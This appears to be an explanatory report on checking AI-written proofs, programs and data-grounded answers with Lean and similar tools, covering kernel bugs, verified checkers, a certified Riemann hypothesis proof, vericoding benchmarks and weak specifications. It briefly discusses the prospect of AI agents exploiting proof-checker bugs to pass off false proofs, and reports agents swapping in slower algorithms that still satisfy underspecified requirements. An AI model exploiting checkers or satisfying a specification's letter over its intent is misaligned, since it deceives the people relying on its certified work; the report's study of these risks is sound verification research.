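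In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that it exploited a Lean function for cutting a piece out of a text. If someone asks for a piece that starts extremely far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Evaluating the definition proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation, which runs the compiled version, proved that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Lean derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction and displayed its blue check marks.

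The kernel had worked correctly. It had accepted the compiled function's result as an axiom, as it always does with native evaluation, and `#print axioms` listed that axiom next to the three standard ones. A reader who looked only at the check marks would have been fooled, though the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the danger to the computer's memory within about three hours and the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

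Nobody seems to have caught an AI system using such a bug on its own initiative. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, Rute had described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare. Both follow the field closely, so their reports are somewhat reassuring, but a successful exploit might look like an ordinary proof to anyone who hadn't run the stricter checks. Models that can find kernel bugs when asked could also come across one while searching for a proof.

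### Whether a second checker helps

If two checkers each wrongly accept one in 1,000 faulty proofs, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one faulty proof in a million. The Collatz disproof shows two ways this calculation can fail. First, checkers can share mistakes. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions. Second, a faulty proof can be deliberately chosen to exploit unrelated bugs. The disproof combined the two unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda, so the chance that a random faulty proof would hit both was irrelevant.

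Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks this approach is misguided. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he argues that proof assistants needn't store *proof objects*, the complete records that independent checkers read. Robin Milner showed how to do without them half a century ago. In his design, theorems are a special type of data that only the kernel can create. Any theorem in memory must therefore have come from the rules of logic, so the program can discard the steps that led to it. Paulson sees stored proof objects as a burdensome backup that may fail when needed, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

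Paulson also objects to what Lean puts in its kernel. Isabelle constructs recursive types and functions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds them into its kernel, which makes the kernel larger and leaves more room for bugs like the one in July. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with smaller kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He calls Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

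De Moura published his postmortem two days later. In it he defends the practice Paulson had attacked, though he doesn't mention Paulson. He thinks independent checking still works, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He also argues that proof objects allow the kernel to run in its own process, away from code that might tamper with it.

The bug hunt weakens Paulson's point about the missing example, since nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam's search found in the official kernel. These were deliberate tests, though, not false theorems that people had believed. De Moura's argument about separate processes matters more for AI-written proofs. Milner's design protects the kernel only as well as the programming language and the computer's memory do. Someone who receives millions of lines of untrusted code has good reason to want a file that other programs can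 check on another machine.

Paulson has a stronger case about the size of the kernel. Breitner finds the theory behind Lean's nested definitions plausible, but he says the code for them is full of "hairy bookkeeping" where bugs were more likely. In the summer of 2026 he wrote a tool that builds every kind of type definition Lean allows from five basic types and proves that the usual rules hold for the result. This is close to what Paulson asks for, and it suggests that Lean's kernel could be much simpler. Breitner's colleagues have since begun to simplify the logic so that checkers are easier to write, and he counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection.

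### Checkers with a proof of their own

A checker can accept a false theorem if its program departs from Lean's logic or if the logic itself is inconsistent. All the 2026 kernel bugs for which de Moura gives a cause were programming mistakes. Hales finds some reassurance about the logic in Werner's translation between type theory and set theory, but Werner's paper appeared 16 years before Lean and covers a related type theory rather than Lean's own. A verified checker can address both problems.

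*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, as in Breitner's abandoned checker, types stand for sets, and a proof of a statement stands for a member of the statement's set. A false statement's set is empty, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

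The model follows earlier work by Mario Carneiro, one of Mathlib's founders. It needs more than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because Lean arranges its types in an endless sequence of levels called universes. Each universe contains the one before it and everything that Lean's rules can build from its own members. A set that can represent such a universe must be so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. Carneiro's model therefore uses ZFC with additional axioms for *inaccessible cardinals*, which are sizes of infinite sets that can't be reached from smaller ones by the usual operations. Most set theorists consider these axioms safe. The proof about con-leche assumes that this set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

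Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the official kernel could have led it to accept a faulty proof about the new one. The faulty proof would have to exploit that bug, though, and other checkers can examine the same proof. Someone also has to read the theorem about con-leche and confirm that it expresses what users want from a checker, but the theorem is a single statement that needs only one careful reading.

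The theorem is about con-leche's logical definition, but the computer runs machine code compiled from it, and the two can disagree. The string bug was one such disagreement, and *who watches the watchers* describes another bug in the software that supports compiled Lean programs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Lean and Rust have different compilers, so the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both programs, though a mistake in the theorem about con-leche's method would affect both.

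The proof doesn't make con-leche slower than the official kernel. con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Since October 2026, Lean has had a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs an exported proof through the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted instead of silently giving a wrong answer. Carneiro has been working on verifying lean4lean for years, and de Moura expected him to finish within months, which would give Lean a third verified kernel.

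Proof size is now a greater obstacle than speed. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current method won't work at that scale because it exports the whole proof as one text file and starts from the beginning each time. De Moura wants more compact files and checkers that examine only what has changed.

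### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the first major test of this procedure. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes what Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, which was a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The 17 million lines of code contained no comments.

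The first question was the easiest. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s and encodes information about the prime numbers. The statement is that if the function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the function is zero. It also excludes s = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it one. Default values like this make other formal statements go wrong, and the explicit exclusion avoids that problem here.

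Volunteers also tested what the statement implies by combining the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality. This inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, gives an upper limit for the sum of the divisors of every number above 5040. An accidentally trivial statement would not have led to it.

On the second question, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. Another build, in a sandbox without network access, produced the same file. The archive's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definitions.

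For the third, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib, and two comparison tools found an exact match. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a text search found no placeholders or code that bypassed the kernel.

The fourth question mattered more than usual, because some of the code skipped the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The Collatz disproof had reached its bug in a similar way. Maier reports that nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the exported proof, and that Lean's own checker had replayed every module. The communities' statement of 21 November, a day after the release, also lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that its run over the full export was still going on the morning of 22 November. He also reports that the last stage of comparator,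 which Buzzard was waiting for, was still running then. The disagreement about the official kernel matters little for the result, since both verified checkers had accepted the proof and no checker had rejected it.

The archive also contains a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians often use that name for much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. The four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions also depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

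### Truth without an explanation

On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same generalised hypothesis without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months and that Vakil had planned to post it a year later. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

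Experts can follow Masullo's argument, say where it seems to fail and perhaps repair or reuse parts of it, but after months of reading they still couldn't tell whether it was right. Alpöge's proof was certified within about a day, but hardly anyone can follow it. Its certificate also establishes that Masullo's conclusion is true. That doesn't show whether his draft proves it, because a faulty proof can have a true conclusion.

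Alpöge has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of his own argument. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, about 270 times the length of Masullo's draft, and decided not to publish it. His note describes the main idea in fragments. The idea adapts a method that had already worked for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis and that relies on polynomials with many repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, and Alpöge credits Claude with finding a substitute. The note gives specialists a place to start, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last.

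How much the missing explanation matters depends on how someone wants to use the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding Alpöge's code, although the rest of each argument still needs to be correct. Someone who wants to extend the theorem to other L-functions needs to know why the proof works, which no checker can show.

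Alpöge plans to write a proper account. The existing certificate won't cover it because, as Bastounis and colleagues said in the Navier–Stokes case, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that a written argument for the same theorem is correct. Readers will already know that the account's conclusion is true, but they will still have to check its argument.

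## Certifying programs written by AI

The same checkers verify proofs about programs and proofs about numbers. But unlike the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that a program is correct rarely has a formal statement in advance. When an AI system writes a new billing program and reports that it is correct, someone has to write down what a correct billing program does before that claim can be proved.

This formal statement is the program's *specification*. It usually consists of a *precondition*, which inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which relates each output to its input. The certificate is a proof that the output satisfies the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition. A test covers only one input. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

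### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose an AI system has to write a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the specification requires only that the numbers in the output never decrease. Here are the specification and a program that meets it, in Lean:

```
def Sorts (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem emptyListSorts : Sorts (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
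```

The program is useless because it ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The proof is still valid, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

To exclude it, the specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, written `(sort l).Perm l` in Lean. Weaker requirements still accept some wrong outputs. The table shows which wrong outputs each specification accepts for the input 3, 1, 3, whose correct output is 1, 3, 3.

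| Specification | Empty list | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output never decreases | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| It also has the same length as the input | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| It also contains the same numbers, ignoring repeats | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| It never decreases and is a rearrangement of the input | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

A program can meet the last specification by sorting everything after the first number and then inserting the first number right after all the smaller ones. Inserting a number this way keeps an ordered list ordered and adds exactly that number. So if the program sorts every list of some length correctly, it also sorts every list one number longer. It returns an empty list unchanged, which is correct, so by induction it sorts lists of every length.

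This specification determines the output completely, because a list of whole numbers has only one ordered rearrangement. But it doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries rearrangements one by one until it finds an ordered one also meets the specification, even though a list of 20 different numbers has 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements.

### How well AI writes verified programs

*Vericoding* means having AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested nine models on this task in Lean, Dafny and Verus (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025). Dafny is a programming language in which developers write specifications and hints next to the code, and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Verus works the same way for Rust programs.

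Later benchmarks set different tasks. *VeriContest* (2026) gives models an ordinary description of a programming-contest problem and also tests whether they can write the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses whole projects made of many connected parts. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues worked on the VeriContest problems with a verifier they had developed.

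| Benchmark | What the AI had to write | Source of the specifications | Best result for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Program and proof | Existing benchmarks, programming exercises and library documentation, often translated by AI | 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus, 18% in Lean |
| *VeriContest* | Specification, program and proof | The AI itself | 7% in Verus |
| Ye and colleagues | Program and proof for a whole project | Verified projects, or AI drafts based on Python projects, all reviewed by people | 27 of 43 projects in Lean |
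| Serbanuta and colleagues | Proof only | VeriContest's expert-reviewed specifications, restated by software and AI | All 1,007 problems in Lean |

The largest improvement has been in writing proofs. When GPT-5.5 was given both the specification and the program, it proved only 14% of the VeriContest problems on its first attempt. Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. Unlike GPT-5.5, it could revise its proofs in response to Lean's error messages. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so better feedback was not the only reason for the improvement; the model was also better. However, the Verus proofs were public by then, so the model may have seen some of them. *AxDafny* (2026) also found that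 feedback helps, and that it keeps helping for more rounds when models write whole programs than when they fill in missing proof hints.

One of the contest problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly removes the last digit of one number and appends it to another. Starting from 123 and 0, it reaches 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. Opus proved the program correct with a loop invariant, which in this example states that moving the remaining digits across in the same way gives 321 at every stage. The specification defines the right answer by almost the same procedure, so both the program and the specification could contain the same misunderstanding of the task and the proof would still succeed.

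Large projects were harder. The best agent in Ye and colleagues' study, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects, and 10 projects weren't completed by any agent. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on a few general facts about the whole project that it hadn't found. Newer models may do better. In five cases an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that still met the specifications, which didn't mention speed.

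If proofs are no longer the main obstacle, specifications may be. GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 57% of the VeriContest problems and acceptable programs for 98%. If these successes were independent and every proof succeeded, it would produce a specification, program and proof from the description for only about 56% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results carry over to programs whose specifications must be written from scratch.

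### Weak, impossible and mistaken specifications

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their successful results by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than the intended property.

In a small example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a language model wrote a flawed specification for a Java method that should swap uppercase and lowercase letters and leave other characters unchanged. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into A would also pass. It doesn't restrict what happens to capitals. The precondition excludes characters such as + and ~, so the proof doesn't cover them.

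People make such mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 human-written specifications. They found faults in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P, then Q". A sorting specification with this mistake would require that, for every position i, the list has a position i + 1 and the number there is at least as large as the number at i. No non-empty finite list satisfies this, because nothing comes after the last position.

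Impossible specifications, like misstated theorems that are false, tend to be discovered when someone attempts a proof. But when agents tried to write and verify programs for CLEVER's faulty specifications, they exposed only about half of them. For most of the others, the agents produced a program and a valid proof that it met the faulty specification.

Estimates of how often models write good specifications vary widely, largely because researchers use different measures. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model try to prove that each specification accepted hundreds of correct outputs, then looked for wrong outputs that the specification also accepted. Only 28% of the best model's specifications passed both steps. But just 30% of specifications written by experts passed the proof step, so most failures probably reflect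 the difficulty of the proofs. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, given guidelines and examples, wrote defensible specifications for 157 of CLEVER's 161 tasks. Claude judged whether the specifications were defensible, and the researchers inspected its judgements.

A simple way to find weak specifications is to test them on inputs with known right and wrong outputs, as in the sorting table. Serbanuta and colleagues did this with VeriContest's test cases and confirmed 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications. The tests couldn't settle the rest, in some cases because they contained claims about infinitely many values. AI agents reviewed the unsettled specifications, some only by sample, and found none that were wrong. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers off by one, and scores a specification by the share it rejects.

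This method can raise false alarms when an input has several correct outputs, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out. For instance, if a program sorts orders by date, swapping two orders from the same day gives another correct output, which a good specification should accept.

One can also test a specification by altering the program and verifying it again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak to exclude the changed behaviour. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) applied this test to 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the undetected changes by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. An undetected change doesn't always indicate a weak specification, because some changes don't affect the output. For example, the sorting program would produce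 the same output if it inserted each number after any equal ones instead of before them.

To catch specifications that are too strong, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't establish that a specification is faithful.

### From production code to a theorem

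Proving something about software already in use takes further steps. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, worked on Rust code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two projects for cryptographically proving that a computer ran a computation correctly. The tools Aeneas and Hax translated Rust functions into Lean. In the translation, an operation that could overflow returns either a result or a failure, so a proof has to show that the failure never occurs. People wrote the specifications, people and AI systems wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them.

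Their most thorough result concerns a step that halves the size of a polynomial f. Any polynomial can be split into its even and odd powers, so that f(x) = E(x²) + x × O(x²) for two smaller polynomials E and O. The program receives f(x), f(−x) and a number β, and computes

(f(x) + f(−x)) ÷ 2 + β × (f(x) − f(−x)) ÷ 2x

Adding f(x) and f(−x) cancels the odd powers, and subtracting them cancels the even ones, so the result is E(x²) + β × O(x²). The program does this arithmetic modulo a prime p. The proof shows that the translated program computes this value and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows, if p² fits into 64 bits and all inputs are smaller than p.

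The theorem covers a simplified version of Plonky3's function that works for one kind of number. The team wrote this version because Aeneas can't translate the original, which works for many kinds. They describe the two as equivalent, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The trusted base also includes the translation tools, the Rust compiler and the hardware, and other code has to call the function only with inputs that satisfy the precondition. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between Rust programs and Hax's translations of them into F\*, another verification language. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge such gaps and say they used only simple functions that Hax translates reliably.

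Another function computes how far each round should shrink the polynomial. The AI prover Aleph proved that this amount never exceeds a fixed maximum and, when no further input is due, never exceeds the distance to the final size. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems, but the polynomial would never shrink. Klaus and colleagues stated four more theorems about this function. Their summary table lists all six under "What was proved", but according to the text, the other four still contain the placeholder `sorry`.

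The team had to find loop invariants by hand and saw no sign that AI provers could do this. Opus 5.5 found one for the digit-reversing program a few months later, so this limit was probably temporary. Choosing what to prove is harder to delegate, since it depends on what the software's users need.

### Faults in verified software

Researchers have long tested whether verified programs work as well as their proofs suggest. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs to find compilers that crashed or translated them wrongly. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. According to a passage from the study quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors found in every other compiler. Six years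 of processor time found no wrong translations in the early 2011 version. The errors in earlier versions were in a part without a proof. John Regehr, one of the researchers, notes in a blog post that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017), in a post to a system safety mailing list, warned that these figures could mislead on their own. The paper reports that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the layer that connects verified code to the rest of the computer. The researchers spent more than eight months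 looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. For example, if a bank's specification doesn't require the system to carry out each request at most once, a verified system could make the same payment twice when the network delivers a request twice.

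Faults in specifications and proofs have also turned up in recent cryptographic software. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specification and proof code, including a wrong constant and a missing step in a calculation. Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a proof about source code is not an unconditional proof about the program that users run. Kobeissi mainly complains that users often can't tell which parts the proofs cover.

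The best-documented test of an AI-verified program was run on lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent ran the program on 105 million inputs, many of them malformed. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

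The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte archive could be marked as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The second was in the software that all compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far more data than it had reserved space for.

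The theorem about lean-zip doesn't rule out either bug. It covers files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file, and it assumes that the supporting software reserves memory correctly. It also doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. According to a presentation by the Lean project (2026), lean-zip passed zlib's test suite, which is a kind of evidence that the theorem doesn't provide. The search for bugs took about 19 hours and needed no specification beyond the expectation that a program shouldn't crash or corrupt memory, so it takes little effort to add such testing for code that the theorems don't cover.

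## Certifying answers drawn from documents, rules and data

People often ask AI systems questions whose answers come from a contract, a table of statistics or a company's rules. A certificate for such an answer can show that the claim C follows from the evidence E (written E ⊢ C), but not that E is true, up to date or complete.

### A valid proof from a false table

Suppose a table of Alpine peaks gives the height of Mont Blanc as 4,500 metres and that of Monte Rosa as 4,634. An AI system reads the table, answers that Monte Rosa is higher, and attaches this Lean proof:

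```
example (height : String → Nat)
    (h1 : height "Mont Blanc" = 4500)
    (h2 : height "Monte Rosa" = 4634) :
    height "Mont Blanc" < height "Monte Rosa" := by
  omega
```

The lines `h1` and `h2` are premises copied from the table, and `omega` is an instruction that proves simple facts about whole numbers. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the premises. But Mont Blanc is about 4,806 metres high, so the answer is false. Running more checkers wouldn't help, since the error is in a premise.

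The false height comes from *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), which altered tables to test whether AI systems would follow them or repeat what they had learned in training. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the altered table in 26 of 40 questions without tools for looking up cells, and in 34 with them. Ren's own system, EG-VAR, which must prove its answer in Lean from the table's contents, followed the table every time. Following the table is an advantage when the table is right and the model's training data are out of date. When the table is wrong, as here, the certified system gives a false answer where a model that ignores the table gives the true one.

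### Tying each figure to a data entry

A model can misreport a figure even when it has the right data. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, gives the example of a model that puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6%, when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. Under PCN, the model attaches to each figure the identifier of a data entry, which contains the official value, what it measures, the country, the year and the unit. Before the text appears on the screen, a program looks up the entry and compares the two numbers by a declared rule. The rule can require one of the following:

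- The numbers are equal.
- They are equal after rounding to a stated number of decimals.
- They are equal after a change of scale, such as "5.7 thousand" for 5,700.
- They differ by no more than a stated tolerance, and the text includes a word such as "about".

A figure that passes the comparison is marked as verified. One that fails gets a warning, and a figure with no identifier gets no mark. The display program adds the marks, so a model can't obtain one by writing a tick or the word "verified". Each figure needs one lookup and one comparison, which take negligible time compared with the model's writing of the text.

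How much the mark means depends on the rule for comparing numbers. Solatorio's rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers and the official value is 5.7, a displayed figure of 6 passes, but so does 6.4, because all three numbers round to 6. It would be safer to round only the official value and require the displayed figure to equal the result.

A larger gap is that the program checks only the number, not the sentence around it. If a model wrote "unemployment in the Philippines was 5.7%" and attached the identifier of the growth figure, the number would match and get the mark. A reader could find the mistake only by opening the entry's details. Solatorio acknowledges that PCN covers only numbers and that readers may take the mark as approval of the whole answer. Coverage also depends on the model, because any figure it leaves without an identifier stays unverified.

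### Deriving an answer from a table

Many answers, such as a total or the name of the highest peak, need some reasoning over several cells. EG-VAR handles these in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal.
2. The model requests data from the table, and an ordinary program looks up the cells and records the results as axioms. The model can't add axioms of its own.
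3. Rules written in advance for that table turn facts about cells into facts about the world. For example, they turn "the height column contains 4500 in the row for Mont Blanc" into "Mont Blanc is 4,500 metres high".
4. The model writes a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. If the kernel accepts no proof within a set number of attempts, the system abstains.

The rules in the third step are part of the trusted base. If one of them treats a column in feet as metres, every height from that column will be wrong despite having a valid proof. But someone has to review the rules only once per table, however many questions people ask about it. EG-VAR can also grade evidence below "verified", for instance because it is old or conflicts with another source. A conclusion never gets a higher grade than its weakest premise.

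Ren tested the system on 120 questions about tables. Given the correct formal goals, it answered all of them correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. When the model had to write the goals itself, it answered only 101 correctly. It misread four questions and gave no answer to eight, and the other seven involved ambiguous wording or mistakes in the benchmark. Even if those seven count as correct, the total is 108, so requiring a proof reduced the number of correct answers overall. The stronger Claude Opus misread only two questions. As in mathematics, most of the remaining errors come from translating questions into formal goals, and better models make fewer of these errors.

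### Results that are incomplete or out of date

A model can make a false claim even when everything the database returns is true. In an example from *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a certain account during March, according to the records as they stood on 1 March. The database returns its standard page of 100 rows and a note that the total is 343. A model that counts the rows will answer 100 instead of 343.

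To prevent this, Zhang borrows an idea from database theory. The system certifies a claim only if it is true in every possible full result consistent with what the database returned. It can certify "343 accounts were reachable" but not "No account in Ohio was reachable", because the 243 missing rows might include an Ohio account even if the 100 returned rows don't. If 12 of the 100 returned accounts meet some further condition, the system can certify only that the full number is between 12 and 255, since any number of the missing 243 may meet it too.

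This works only if the database records what it left out. Zhang lists nine things that have to be right for a user to rely on an answer or an action based on it:

| What has to be right | In the example |
|---|---|
| The query matches what the user meant | "During March" refers to when the connections existed, not to when someone recorded them |
| The query is valid | It uses the account's real identifier and fields that exist |
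| The database ran it correctly | It searched the records as they stood on 1 March |
| The limits of the result are known | The database delivered 100 of 343 rows, and the total is exact |
| The claim follows from the result | "343" follows and "100" doesn't |
| The system asks or abstains when it should | It asks what "during March" means if different readings give different results |
| The answer remains valid | After a correction to the records on 10 March, the system flags the saved answer before anyone reuses it |
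| Only evidence changes the answer | The question "are you sure it isn't 100?" doesn't change it |
| Actions and disclosures are safe | The system files a fraud report once and shows it only to authorised readers |

Programs can check several of these, such as whether the query is valid and whether the claim follows from the result. No program inside the database can certify that the query matches what the user meant, so someone has to ask the user. Zhang also stresses that a certified claim describes the database, not the world. If a bank failed to record a transfer, 343 is still the correct count for the database, but the data is incomplete.

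### Sources in ordinary language

Deciding whether a contract or medical guideline supports a claim takes some interpretation, because there are no cells to look up as in a table. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses language models for this interpretation and Lean to check how their results are then used. One model splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a weight. Another compares each claim with the retrieved passages and gives separate scores for how strongly they support it and how strongly they contradict it.

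The two scores place each claim in one of four groups: supported, contradicted, contested (both scores are high) or unknown (both are low). The system releases the answer only if supported claims make up a large enough share of the total weight and contradicted and contested claims make up a small enough share.

Koomullil illustrates the need for two scores with an invented medical case. An AI system recommends the blood thinner apixaban for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function, and three guidelines support the choice. But one of the answer's twelve claims is that the patient's kidney function, measured at 22 millilitres per minute, is within the drug's permitted range. In the example, the drug label the system retrieved requires at least 25 for the standard dose. A system that measured only support could score the answer 95% and release it. In the detailed version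 of the case, 92% of the weight is supported and 8% is contradicted, so the system blocks the answer because contradictions exceed the 5% limit.

Lean verifies that the claims are in the right groups, that the shares are correct and that the system stayed within its limits, but it takes the scores as premises. If the model had missed the sentence on the label, the system would have released the recommendation with a valid certificate.

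The method therefore depends on how well a language model recognises contradictions. Koomullil tested this on answers to questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark. The system blocked all 264 answers that had been altered to contradict their sources. At its most lenient setting, it also blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A much simpler rule, which blocked an answer if the model found a strong contradiction in it, blocked 97.7% of the altered answers and 4.4% of the unaltered ones. Most of the benefit came simply from using a model to look for contradictions. The test was fairly easy, because it included only alterations that at least two of three models had already recognised as contradictions.

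### Keeping the certifiable part of an answer

Blocking a whole answer because of one bad claim discards the good ones too. Koomullil's *Maximal Certifiable Residue* is the part of the answer that satisfies all the rules and has the greatest total weight. In another invented example, an answer consists of a diagnosis (weight 3), a recommended drug (2), a dose frequency (1), a statement that an allergy check found no problem (1.5) and a follow-up schedule (0.5). The sources contradict the allergy statement and don't settle the schedule, so both must be removed. Another rule allows the drug only if the sources support the allergy check, so the drug is removed as well. This leaves the diagnosis and the dose frequency, with a combined weight of 4 out of 8. Finding the best selection can be hard when there are many claims, but Lean only has to confirm that no other permitted selection has a greater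 weight.

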